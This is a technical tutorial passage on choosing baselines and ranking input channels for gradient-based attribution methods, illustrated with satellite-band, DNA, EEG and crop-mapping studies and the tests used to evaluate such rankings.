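Using a real input as the baseline avoids impossible values and gives a concrete comparison. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* explains slides that contain tumors by using patches from tumor-free slides as the baseline. It reports that this gives clearer maps than the usual baselines, both for ordinary Integrated Gradients and for its own method. The paper argues against sampling baselines from the whole data set because some will belong to the same class as the input, which makes the differences between classes harder to see.

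If the baseline is a single real input, its peculiarities affect the attributions. When we compare a wheat field with one barley field, the two may also differ in soil, date and haze. The model might respond to any of these, and the channel totals would combine their effects with those of the crop. Averaging over many barley fields reduces the influence of each one, but it doesn't remove systematic differences, such as all the barley images coming from a later month.

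### Averaging over many real inputs

Erion and colleagues developed Expected Gradients to average Integrated Gradients over a set of baselines D, usually the training data:

$$\mathrm{EG}_{c,ij} = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_{c,ij}-x'_{c,ij})\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{c,ij}}\Big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\Big)\right]$$

To compute Expected Gradients, the software draws a baseline and a random α between 0 and 1, computes the gradient at the point a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the input, and multiplies it by the input minus the baseline. It repeats this with new draws and averages the results. Sturmfels and colleagues used 500 draws and found that Expected Gradients approached completeness more slowly than Integrated Gradients did with the same number of gradients. For Expected Gradients, completeness means that the attributions add up to the input's score minus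 the average score of the baselines.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the same formula for GradientSHAP. DeepSHAP can also average over several baselines, by running DeepLIFT against each one. Despite their names, neither method generally returns exact Shapley values. For the earlier min network with a zero baseline, GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP with the Rescale rule both give (0, 2) instead of the Shapley values (1, 1).

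Averaging attributions over many baselines can give a different result from using one average baseline, unless the model is linear, as in 0.5·T + 3·M. Suppose the score is x², and x is −1 in half the training inputs and +1 in the other half. For an input with x = 0, the mean baseline is also 0, so the channel gets an attribution of 0. Expected Gradients averages over the real training inputs, which each have a score of 1, so it gives the channel −1. This correctly shows that the channel's unusual value lowered the score.

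The user still has to choose which real inputs to use. Drawing equally from each class prevents the largest class from dominating. Drawing from only one group, such as healthy patients or a competing crop, makes the comparison more specific. *FRInGe* (2026) describes a variant, Shapley Integrated Gradients, which builds a set of baselines by proportional sampling to better approximate the feature combinations used in Shapley values.

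### Tests of the options

No baseline has proved best in general. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels et al.) removed the highest-ranked pixels from 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how fast the class score fell. Baselines drawn from the training data or from uniform noise did better than most others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test replaced the removed pixels with blurred ones. The paper doesn't choose a best baseline. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that even for a linear model, the replacement value used in such a test can change which attribution method scores best.

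More recent results suggest that the best baseline also depends on the path. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs, using a measure called DiffID for which higher is better:

| method | zero | channel mean | blurred input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
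| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Each method did best with a different baseline. Changing the baseline nearly doubled the score of ordinary Integrated Gradients, so a comparison that used only a zero baseline would have made it look much worse. The test images were photographs with three color channels, and the scores don't measure whether a method credited the right channel.

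Choosing the baseline that produces the most convincing picture is also risky. Sturmfels and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits altered so that the brightness of the top left corner encoded the answer. An edge detector that did not use the network produced a more natural-looking map than Expected Gradients, which highlighted the corner. Removing the corner patch confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. For the digit 0, the corner's brightness was also 0, so a black baseline would have given no credit to the pixels that revealed the answer.

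### One-hot DNA

A baseline of all zeros contains no letter at any position, so it isn't valid DNA. It also gives every absent letter an attribution of 0, because their channels equal the baseline.

Shrikumar and colleagues report sensible results with either background letter frequencies or shuffled sequences. Suppose a position contains A, and a linear model has weights of 2 for A, −1 for C and 0 for G and T. With the earlier background frequencies (0.3 for A and 0.2 for C), A contributes 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. C contributes −1 × −0.2 = 0.2, because its absence raises the score. The position's total is 1.6, compared with 2 for a zero baseline.

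Shuffled sequences have the advantage of being valid DNA, unlike a baseline in which a position is 30% A. But shuffling preserves the count of each letter, so it hides any effect of overall composition. If a model's score depended only on how many Gs a sequence contained, every shuffled copy would have the same score as the original, and the attributions would sum to 0.

A baseline that isn't valid DNA causes a further problem. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, point out that the four values at each position always sum to 1 in real data, so training doesn't determine how the network behaves when they sum to anything else. The gradient can still point toward inputs where the sum isn't 1.

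For example, we could add 5·(A + C + G + T − 1) to the score at one position. This adds 0 for every real sequence but raises all four gradients by 5, perhaps from (3, 1, 1, 3) to (8, 6, 6, 8). Majdandzic and colleagues correct the gradients by subtracting their average over the four letters, which gives (1, −1, −1, 1) in both cases.

With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients would give the extra 5 to whichever letter was present. With background frequencies or a shuffled sequence as the baseline, the differences from the baseline sum to zero across the four letters, so the extra amounts cancel in the position's total but remain in the values for individual letters. To correct those values too, the software should subtract the average gradient across the four letters from each gradient before multiplying by the difference from the baseline.

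In trained networks, Majdandzic and colleagues found that the gradient pointed more than 30° away from the set of valid inputs at about 20–40% of positions, and more than 60° away at about 5–15%. On artificial sequences with known motifs, their correction consistently improved the maps from Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients. They caution that many corrections are small and that other kinds of noise remain. In silico mutagenesis doesn't need the correction because it tests only valid sequences.

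### Impossible zeros and missing MRI sequences

For some measurements, zero is impossible or means something extreme. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A zero baseline represents a fatal level rather than missing information, and blood sugar would get no attribution for a patient whose recorded level was 0. A normal range from healthy patients is a better comparison. Radar data in decibels has a similar problem, since 0 decibels means a ratio of 1, not an absence of signal.

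If a hospital didn't record an MRI sequence, the software may fill the gap with zeros. With a zero baseline, the missing sequence gets an attribution of 0, which shows only that it equals the baseline. Suppose the missing sequence is FLAIR and the model's score includes the term 2F, where F is FLAIR's brightness and averages 3 in complete scans. With an average scan as the baseline, FLAIR gets −6 because the zeros lower the score by 6 relative to that baseline.

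Training determines whether zeros fairly represent a missing sequence. A network trained on many scans with gaps filled by zeros could learn that they mark a missing sequence, but for one trained only on complete scans, the zeros may be unfamiliar input. Bao and colleagues' first microscope model similarly failed when any channel was missing. In either case, channel totals from complete and incomplete scans measure different things, so averaging them would be misleading.

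### Choosing and reporting a baseline

1. Write the question as a comparison, such as "Why did this patch score higher for forest than a typical patch from the other classes?" The second half of the sentence describes the baseline.
2. Find out what the network receives after preprocessing, and convert the baseline back to physical units. Check that each channel's value is possible and that the values could occur together.
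3. Run the network on the baseline. If it already has a high score for the class, the attributions will understate the evidence for that class.
4. List the channels whose values are close to the baseline. A small attribution for one of them doesn't show that the model ignores it.
5. Repeat the analysis with a second reasonable baseline. If the channel ranking changes, report both rankings and the comparison each one makes.
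6. If the baseline is a sample of real inputs, double the sample and check whether the channel totals change.
7. Use the same baseline for every method in a comparison. Otherwise, as Mamalakis and colleagues warn, a difference between baselines can look like a difference between methods.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that authors report the baseline or the distribution it came from, the number of samples and the random seeds. For multichannel data, they should also report the preprocessing and the baseline's value in each channel. A sufficient description for a EuroSAT model might read: "We standardized each band and compared every test patch with 180 training patches, 20 from each of the other nine classes, drawn with seed 7. The average forest score was 6.1 for the test patches and 0.4 for the baselines. Near-infrared ranked first with these baselines and third when we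 used the channel means as the baseline."

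## Ranking the channels and testing the ranking

Ranking channels requires combining position-channel maps over positions, inputs and often classes. Each step can keep or drop the signs of the attributions, and this choice can change which channel ranks first. The two main ways to test the ranking are removing channels from a trained model and retraining with fewer channels. They measure different things and can give opposite results.

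### Signed and absolute sums

Take a data set of two patches with two pixels each. The attributions, and three ways of combining them, are:

| | patch 1 | patch 2 | average signed total | average absolute total | average sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near-infrared | +3, −1 | −4, +2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| red | +1, 0 | +1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Near-infrared has totals of +2 and −2 in the two patches, which average to zero if we keep the signs. Dropping the sign of each patch's total gives 2, and dropping the sign at every pixel gives 5. Red ranks first if we keep the signs and last if we drop them in either way. "Mean absolute attribution" could describe either of the last two columns, so a paper should state whether it drops the sign per patch or per pixel.

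Signed sums preserve completeness, as *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) points out for groups of features in graph networks. They also distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. These properties make them the natural choice for explaining one prediction.

Positive and negative attributions can cancel in a signed mean. In *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations*, Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari (2022) found that absolute values help detect features a network doesn't capture, and that signed means may help separate positive from negative contributions.

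*AtP* (2024), a paper on finding the components behind a language model's behavior, measures cancellation with a ratio that also works for channel totals. If T_n is a channel's total for input n, the ratio is:

$$1-\frac{\left|\sum_n T_n\right|}{\sum_n |T_n|}$$

The ratio is 0 when all the totals have the same sign and 1 when they cancel completely. In the example, it is 1 for near-infrared and 0 for red. When the ratio is high, the model may rely heavily on a channel even though its signed average is low.

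Absolute sums have the opposite weakness, because noise can't cancel. If a band's attributions are random noise of ±0.01 at each of the 4,096 pixels in a EuroSAT patch, their absolute values add up to about 41. A band that really contributes 4 to the score at a single pixel would rank far below the noisy band. Taking the absolute value of each patch's total instead lets much of this noise cancel, but it still misses a band whose positive and negative effects cancel within one patch.

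### Combining several classes

Classes can also differ in the size of their attributions. In the next example, the values are average channel totals for two crops. The normalized column divides each absolute value by the largest in its class before averaging:

| | wheat | grapevine | signed average | absolute average | normalized average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near-infrared | −12 | +1 | −5.5 | **6.5** | 0.67 |
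| red | +9 | +1 | **5** | 5 | 0.54 |
| shortwave infrared | +6 | +3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | **0.75** |

Each rule ranks a different band first. The signed average puts red first because red's attribution is positive for both crops, while the absolute average puts near-infrared first because of its large effect on wheat. Normalizing gives grapevine the same influence as wheat, which moves shortwave infrared to the top.

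Normalization is useful when a rare or low-scoring class matters as much as the others. But if no band has much effect on a class, dividing by the largest value magnifies noise. A table with a row for each class avoids this problem and often answers the reader's question better than one global ranking.

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes features from the input in ranked order and records how fast the model's output falls. An insertion test starts from an input with everything removed and restores the features in the same order. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced both tests for pixels and summarized each by the area under the curve of the model's output. A good ranking gives a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

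To test a channel ranking, replace one whole channel at a time, at every position. If a model adds up contributions of 5, 3 and 1 from three bands, deletion gives:

| order of removal | start | one removed | two removed | all removed | area, as a share of the starting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| largest first | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.35 |
| smallest first | 9 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 0.65 |

Random orders average 0.5 in this model, so 0.35 shows that the ranking is informative.

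The test result depends on whether bands are ranked by signed contribution or by absolute value. If three bands contribute 5, 3 and −4, removing the band worth −4 last lowers the score fastest. A ranking by absolute value removes it second, which raises the score from −1 to 3. That ranking does worse on the test, even though it correctly identifies this band as having the second-largest effect.

*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) proves that ordering features by Shapley value is optimal for additive models but not in general. Redundant channels give a counterexample. Suppose the score is max(x₁, x₂) + x₃, the channels have values 4, 4 and 1, and absent channels are set to zero. The Shapley values are 2, 2 and 1. Inserting the channels in that order gives scores of 4, 4 and 5, while inserting channel 3 second gives 4, 5 and 5. The insertion test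 therefore gives a higher result when one of the two identical channels is ranked last. *WeightedSHAP* (2022) finds that in linear models with correlated features, the Shapley value more often fails to pick the more influential feature as the correlation grows.

The replacement value matters too. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that inserting an oval region into a plain gray image could make a classifier predict a balloon, so they started from a blurred image instead. Replacing a whole band avoids false shapes but can create a spectrum that never occurs in nature.

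Such inputs can make correlated channels look too important. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, simulated an outcome that depended on nine of ten features, five of which had the same coefficient. They gave two of those five a correlation of 0.9, then shuffled one feature at a time and measured how much the error rose. Neural networks and random forests ranked the two correlated features above the other three, and often above a feature with a larger coefficient. Linear models kept the correct order. Hooker and Mentch attribute the misranking to extrapolation, because shuffling one feature produces combinations with no training data nearby, such as pregnant men in a model that uses both sex and pregnancy status.

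Deleting a channel from a single input tests how much the model relied on that channel for that prediction. To test where the channel mattered, we have to remove it from one region at a time. Averaging the effect of deletion over many inputs estimates how much the model relies on the channel in general, although the estimate also depends on how the model responds to the replacement values.

The choice of inputs limits what a deletion test can show. In *EEG-MFTNet*, Andrikopoulos and Mehrkanoon (2026) trained a separate network for each of 25 people to tell imagined left-hand from right-hand movements. They ranked electrodes with Gradient * Input and ran deletion tests for one person in the session with the highest accuracy, after retraining that person's network to give more confident predictions. Average accuracy over all 25 people was 58.9%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The result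 may be right for that person's retrained network, but it is weak evidence about which electrodes the other 24 networks use.

### Retraining on selected channels

Deleting a channel can lower accuracy because the channel carried information or because the model had never seen inputs like the altered ones, and deletion alone doesn't distinguish these causes. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) addressed this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* with a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). They removed the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trained new networks on the altered images and measured the networks' accuracy.

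Retraining had a large effect. When a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs were removed, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but retrained networks reached 63.53%. In artificial data where only four of 16 features were informative, the worst possible ranking seemed to work without retraining. After retraining, accuracy stayed the same until the test began removing the informative features.

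Rankings from Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random ones in this test. Squaring the attributions before ranking, which discards their signs, made both slightly better than random. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found a similar pattern on small photographs. With rankings from DeepSHAP, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were removed, while Grad-CAM's rankings did much better.

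But these results may depend heavily on the shape of the removed area. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each bird photograph at random. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when they removed scattered pixels and 28% when they removed a single rectangle, though neither choice used any information about a model. Blurring the attribution maps improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Grad-CAM's maps are already smooth, so its good score is poor evidence that it describes a model better. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) also shows that the shape of the removed pixels can reveal the class to the retrained network.

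Removing the same whole channels from every input avoids both problems, because the removed region has no shape that could be favored or leak information. For a 13-band model, this also takes less compute than it might seem, since testing a few subsets of channels is often enough.

One objection from Song and colleagues still applies to channels. Suppose the label depends only on channel 1, and an attribution method ranks channel 1 first for half of a set of models and channel 2 first for the other half. A fixed ranking that always puts channel 1 first gets a better retraining score than the method, though it contains no information about any of the models. The retraining score measures how well a ranking identifies the channels that are informative in the data, which aren't necessarily the channels a particular model uses.

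| test | what changes | question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| deletion or insertion on one input | the input | local |
| deletion or insertion averaged over many inputs | the inputs | model |
| retraining on selected channels | the model | task |

A retraining test also needs a comparison set of channels. In *SHAP-AAD*, Salmi, Lu and Chen (2025) used DeepSHAP to rank 64 EEG electrodes in a network that detects which of two speakers a person is listening to. They then trained a second type of network on the top-ranked electrodes. It reached 79.21% accuracy with 32 electrodes and 81.06% with all 64. Salmi and colleagues conclude that the selection preserved the informative electrodes, but they report no result for 32 random or bottom-ranked electrodes, which might have done equally well.

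Redundancy makes this a real possibility in EEG. *Graph Learning for Cross-Subject, Cross-Population EEG Emotion Decoding* (2026) cut the electrodes from 62 to an average of six with little loss of accuracy, which declined only when an average of two remained. Removing any one of the model's seven frequency bands changed the accuracy by less than one percentage point, but that doesn't mean that none of the seven matters.

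### The PASTIS study

Researchers often support a band ranking by showing that it agrees with earlier work. *XAI-Guided Enhancement of Vegetation Indices for Crop Mapping* (2024), for example, ranked a shortwave infrared band and a red-edge band (between red and near-infrared) highest, and cited two earlier studies that favored the same regions of the spectrum. Tahiliani and colleagues tested whether such agreement, together with good deletion scores, predicts which bands are worth keeping.

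The analysis used PASTIS, a set of 2,433 Sentinel-2 image series of French farmland. Each series covers 128 × 128 pixels in ten bands on 38 to 61 dates. The model, U-TAE, combines a convolutional network with attention over the dates and labels every pixel with a crop. Most of the analysis used seven crops that an earlier 18-class model had classified well.

Tahiliani and colleagues trained the seven-crop model twice with the same code, settings and random seed. The two runs still diverged because some graphics-processor operations are not deterministic. Their accuracy was nearly identical, with a mean intersection over union (mIoU) of 0.9131 for Run A and 0.9137 for Run B. mIoU is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each crop divided by their combined area, averaged over crops.

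They ranked the bands in three ways:

- GradientSHAP, which averages gradients between the input and real baselines. They summed its absolute values over time.
- Shapley sampling, which estimates Shapley values by adding whole bands to an all-zero input in 30 orders per patch. They kept the signs.
- Occlusion, which sets one band to zero and records the drop in the probability of the correct crop.

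All three gave high ranks to red-edge, near-infrared and shortwave infrared bands, as earlier crop studies would suggest. But the top band depended on how the values were combined. For Shapley sampling, the signed average over crops put B07 (red-edge) first, averaging absolute values put B08 (near-infrared) first, and normalizing each crop put B04 (red) first.

The methods also disagreed about individual crops. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between the methods' band rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The second column is for a new model, which Tahiliani and colleagues trained on ten principal components (uncorrelated combinations of the bands) instead of the bands themselves.

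| pair of methods | original bands | uncorrelated components |
|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP and Shapley sampling | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| GradientSHAP and Occlusion | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Shapley sampling and Occlusion | 0.78 | 0.79 |

They conclude that correlation between the bands, rather than the methods, causes most of the disagreement. The second column supports a large role for correlation, but the methods were also set up differently. GradientSHAP used absolute values and real baselines, while the other two used signed values and baselines of zero. A band that counts strongly against a crop would rank high under GradientSHAP and low under the other two, even if all three methods agreed about its effect.

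#### Deletion with three replacements

Tahiliani and colleagues then removed the bands from Run B in ranked order. They replaced each band with zero, with its mean or with the same band from a random other patch. The areas under the curves were:

| ranking | zero: deletion | zero: insertion | mean: deletion | mean: insertion | other patch: deletion | other patch: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
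| Shapley sampling | 0.074 | 0.641 | 0.225 | 0.472 | 0.250 | 0.386 |
| Occlusion | 0.079 | 0.556 | 0.226 | 0.458 | 0.242 | 0.411 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.260 | 0.176 | 0.299 | 0.330 | 0.286 | 0.324 |
| random order | 0.245 | 0.246 | 0.343 | 0.352 | 0.324 | 0.326 |

Shapley sampling and Occlusion beat the random order with all three replacements, which is good evidence that they describe how this model responds when bands are removed. Their advantage is largest with zeros, partly because both methods also use zeros to compute their rankings. With bands from other patches, Shapley sampling's lead over the random order shrinks from 0.171 to 0.074, and Occlusion overtakes it.

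GradientSHAP does worse than random when deleted channels are set to zero, but better than random in the other two deletion tests. Someone who tested only with zeros would have rejected it too quickly. It is also at a disadvantage because it ranks channels by absolute value, and these tests favor signed rankings.

#### Retraining gives opposite answers

For the retraining test, Tahiliani and colleagues trained new models on five bands at a time, with five random seeds for each set. The sets came from the Shapley rankings of Run A and Run B:

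| bands used for retraining | Run A's ranking | Run B's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| top five | 0.8893 | 0.9053 |
| bottom five | 0.9047 | 0.8982 |

Using all ten bands gave a score of 0.9106, and using one random set of five gave 0.9021. Run A's top five bands did significantly worse than its bottom five, while Run B's top five did significantly better. Yet the two top fives differ by only one band, which is B12 (shortwave infrared) in Run A and B05 (red edge) in Run B.

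Run A's result didn't come from a single unlucky seed, because its top five bands also scored lowest of 23 five-band sets at a matched seed. But the result disappeared when the aggregation changed. Ranking the bands by absolute value swapped only B06 and B08, and the new top five scored 0.9014 against 0.8952 for the new bottom five. That comparison used three seeds and fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

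The differences are also small. In run A, the scores for the top five and bottom five bands differ by about 0.015. A model trained on only B03, the lowest-ranked band (green), still reached 0.8034. When Tahiliani and colleagues retrained on the top or bottom one, two or three bands, they found no significant differences.

They repeated the test with all 18 crop classes, using a ranking from that model. Every set of five bands scored between 0.026 and 0.032 lower than all ten. The top five scored 0.005 higher than the bottom five, which wasn't a significant difference. So the reversal in Run A doesn't extend to the harder task, but the ranking doesn't provide a clear benefit there either.

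#### How much the bands overlap

To measure redundancy, Tahiliani and colleagues used the participation ratio, computed from the eigenvalues λ of the bands' correlation matrix:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

The correlation matrix of two bands with correlation r has eigenvalues 1 + r and 1 − r, so the ratio is 2/(1 + r²). It is 2 when the bands are uncorrelated, 1.10 when r = 0.9 and 1 when they are identical. For five bands, the ratio can range from 1 to 5, but over all 252 possible sets of five it ranged only from 1.35 to 2.62.

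This explains why so many sets perform about equally well, but not which set performs best. Run A's top five channels had a higher ratio than its bottom five (2.39 against 1.81), yet retraining on the top five gave lower accuracy. Across the 23 retrained sets, no measure of redundancy predicted accuracy.

The answer also depends on the type of model, so even the task question has to specify one. A simpler classifier that processed one pixel at a time did better with Run A's top five bands than with 92% of the other sets, but better with Run A's bottom five than with only 19%. Tahiliani and colleagues suggest that U-TAE can do without some bands because it also uses spatial context.

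#### What limits the study

The study covers one architecture and one data set. It didn't test DeepLIFT or plain Integrated Gradients, and the retraining used only Shapley rankings, so it can't show which gradient-based method ranks channels best. The Shapley and Occlusion values also explain class probabilities rather than class scores.

Its main result still matters to anyone choosing sensors. A ranking can agree with domain knowledge and pass deletion tests but still fail to identify the best bands for retraining. However, poor retraining results don't show that the ranking was wrong about which bands Run A relied on. A trained model may depend on its top five bands even if a new model could learn to use the others equally well.

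### Duplicate channels

The smallest case of redundancy is a pair of identical channels. Suppose x₁ = x₂ in all the data, and both are 3 in the input we want to explain. The models below then give the same score for every real input. With a zero baseline, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values all give the attributions shown:

| model | attributions (x₁, x₂) | score if x₁ is set to 0 | score if x₂ is set to 0 |
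|---|---|---|---|
| y = x₁ | (3, 0) | 0 | 3 |
| y = x₂ | (0, 3) | 3 | 0 |
| y = (x₁ + x₂)/2 | (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| y = 10x₁ − 9x₂ | (30, −27) | −27 | 30 |

Each attribution is correct about its model, but none shows which channel is necessary for the task. A new model could perform the task with either channel removed, but not with both removed.

These models have the same test accuracy, so the training data can't determine which one a training run will produce. The result may depend on the starting weights, the order of the examples or small numerical differences. Real bands aren't exact copies, but when they are nearly the same, training can similarly produce models that rely on different bands. This probably explains how Run A and Run B could reach the same accuracy with different rankings.

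In the last model, deletion exaggerates the importance of x₁. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the score by 30, ten times the score itself, because an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 3 never occurs in the data. Setting both x₁ and x₂ to zero lowers the score by 3 in every model.

Shapley values can be computed by using the known channels to predict the missing ones. If the average score is 0, this method gives (1.5, 1.5) for all four models, because knowing either channel reveals the other. An engineer therefore can't use these values to find out which sensor failure would break the model.

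Training can instead spread the credit across correlated features. Chen and colleagues found that elastic net, a linear method with a penalty that discourages relying on only one of several correlated features, spread credit among correlated genes within the model itself. Averaging attributions over many training runs can give a similar result. If half the runs produce y = x₁ and half produce y = x₂, the average attribution is (1.5, 1.5), which describes the training procedure rather than either model.

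The sum of the two attributions is more stable. It is 3 in all four models, including the one with attributions of 30 and −27. For Integrated Gradients, models that agree whenever x₁ = x₂ give the same sum, even if they are nonlinear, as long as the two channels are equal in both the input and the baseline. This is because the path then passes only through inputs where the models agree. With real bands the sums will match only approximately, but reporting a total for "the two near-infrared bands" is usually safer than ranking one above the other.

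### Checks to run, in order

1. Decide which question the ranking must answer. For one prediction or one trained model, steps 2 to 6 are enough. A claim about which channels the task needs also requires step 7.
2. Compute signed totals, absolute totals and a separate ranking for each class. Report the cancellation ratio for any channel whose rank changes, and state where the calculation drops the signs.
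3. Calculate the correlations between channels on the training data. Group the channels that nearly duplicate each other, and report each group's signed total alongside the individual values.
4. Delete whole channels in ranked order, in reverse order and in several random orders. Use at least two replacement values, one of them taken from real inputs. If the ranked order doesn't beat the random ones, don't use the ranking to describe the model.
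5. Delete each correlated group as a unit. A group can matter even when removing any one of its channels has no effect.
6. Train the model again with a different seed and repeat the ranking. Claims about this type of model should include only what both runs support. A claim about the model already in use can rest on that model alone.
7. Retrain on the top channels, the bottom channels and several random sets of the same size, with at least five seeds each. Take the rankings from more than one training run and compute them on data that the final accuracy test doesn't use. If the random sets do as well as the top channels, the ranking is no reason to choose one sensor over another.

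## What comparisons on multichannel data have found

Few published comparisons test Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients on the same multichannel model. Researchers rarely know which channels a trained model uses, so they score the methods against something they can measure, such as the effect of masking a channel or the position of a signal they planted in the data. Using different standards explains some of the apparent contradictions between studies.

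### Satellite bands

Ma and colleagues compared several methods on satellite bands to test their own, Spectral-Spatial Interpretation (SSI). SSI divides an image into a grid of cells and calculates a Shapley value for each channel in each cell while leaving the other cells unchanged.

Let w_g(R) be the rise in the class score when a masked cell g gets back the channels in the set R. With C channels, the value of channel c in that cell is:

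$$\Phi(g,c)=\sum_{R\,\not\ni\, c}\frac{|R|!\,(C-|R|-1)!}{C!}\Big[w_g(R\cup\{c\})-w_g(R)\Big]$$

The sum covers every set R that doesn't contain c. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the channels in R come before c.

Within a cell, the values add up to the full effect of masking it. For example, if masking both bands of a field cell lowers the score from 9 to 4, the values for near-infrared and red add up to 5.

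The values for different cells don't add up in the same way. Ma and colleagues give the example of a score that is 1 if two cells are both intact and 0 otherwise. Masking either cell lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the values sum to 2. If one intact cell were enough, masking either one alone would leave the score at 1, and the values would sum to 0. Many cells in a patch of solid forest may be interchangeable in this way, so SSI's channel totals can understate how much the model relies on a band that it uses everywhere.

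Ma and colleagues used three data sets. CUB-200 contains color photographs of 200 bird species, EuroSAT has 13 bands, and HLS Burn Scar has six-band satellite images with outlines of burned land. They divided the bird photographs into a 16 × 16 grid and the other images into an 8 × 8 grid. For Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP, they summed each channel's attributions within each cell. They also tested KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by masking random sets of cell-channel pairs, and a rank-1 map, made by multiplying a heat map from RISE by the drop in score from masking each whole channel.

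The table gives the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) when the test masks cell-channel pairs in ranked order. "Mean" and "zero" are the values that replace the masked pairs.

| method | birds, mean | birds, zero | EuroSAT, mean | EuroSAT, zero | burn scars, mean | burn scars, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | 0.0088 | 0.0063 | 0.1397 | 0.0763 | 0.1545 | 0.1203 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.0112 | 0.0083 | 0.2097 | 0.1434 | 0.2160 | 0.1785 |
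| DeepSHAP | 0.0112 | 0.0083 | 0.2078 | 0.1444 | 0.2149 | 0.1776 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.0178 | 0.0154 | 0.2434 | 0.1521 | 0.2096 | 0.1555 |
| rank-1 map | 0.0183 | 0.0142 | 0.2130 | 0.1599 | 0.2888 | 0.1971 |

SSI came first in every column, while Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP nearly tied. The largest gap between those two was 0.0019, on EuroSAT, where each value had an uncertainty of about 0.03. The near tie fits the observation by Ancona and colleagues, and later by Singh and colleagues, that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule closely approximates Integrated Gradients. On convolutional networks like these, the choice between the two can depend on convenience. DeepSHAP was not faster here, because it used 1,000 background samples while Integrated Gradients used 300 steps.

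#### How much of SSI's lead comes from the test

SSI computes attributions by masking channels in grid cells, and the deletion test masks the same cells with the same replacement values, which gives SSI an advantage. The PASTIS study gave some methods a similar advantage by using zeros for both attribution and deletion. Masking alone doesn't guarantee a good score, though, since KernelSHAP also uses it and did worse than Integrated Gradients on EuroSAT.

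Ma and colleagues also tested the burn-scar model with ROAD, a deletion test that Rong and colleagues designed to leave fewer artifacts. SSI still did best, but its lead over Integrated Gradients was 0.017, compared with 0.062 in the ordinary test with mean replacement. Some other results changed more:

| method on burn scars | mean replacement | ROAD |
|---|---|---|
| SSI | 0.155 | 0.114 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.185 | 0.135 |
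| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.185 | 0.143 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.216 | 0.132 |
| rank-1 map | 0.289 | 0.129 |

Lower is better in both columns. Expected Gradients and Guided Integrated Gradients scored better than ordinary Integrated Gradients in the first test but not in the second. The rank-1 map came last in the first test and nearly tied with Integrated Gradients in the second. SSI came first in both tests, but the order of the other methods depends on how the test removes a value.

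The sampling behind SSI is also less precise than Ma and colleagues suggest. SSI tries only ten random orders of the 13 bands per cell, which already takes up to 8,960 forward passes per patch. They calculate, with 95% confidence, that the error in every value is below 0.0067, and they describe this as well below the gaps between methods. But the two can't be compared directly, because the error is in units of attribution and the gaps are differences in area under a deletion curve. A band's attribution in one cell varied by no more than about 0.0093 between orders, so an error of 0.0067 would be large, though the real error may be much smaller than this bound.

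#### Rank-1 maps and whole bands

The rank-1 map was clearly worse than Integrated Gradients on burn scars with mean replacement, but about as good on EuroSAT (0.2130 against 0.2097). So a rank-1 map isn't always worse than a noisy position-channel map, even though it has the same mix of bands at every position.

Ma and colleagues also replaced each method's map with its closest rank-1 approximation and repeated the deletion test. With mean replacement, the area for SSI rose from 0.1397 to 0.1682 on EuroSAT and from 0.1545 to 0.1657 on burn scars. They suggest that the approximation gets worse as the number of channels grows. But for Integrated Gradients, the area rose more on burn scars, which has six bands (0.056), than on EuroSAT, which has 13 (0.017).

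The RISE-based map is already rank-1, so its closest rank-1 approximation is the map itself, and it should get the same result in both tests. But its result changed from 0.2130 to 0.1969 on EuroSAT, and from 0.1971 to 0.2229 on burn scars with zero replacement. Something else must have differed between the tests, perhaps the sample of images. Most of the changes for SSI are no larger than these, so they are weak evidence about rank-1 maps.

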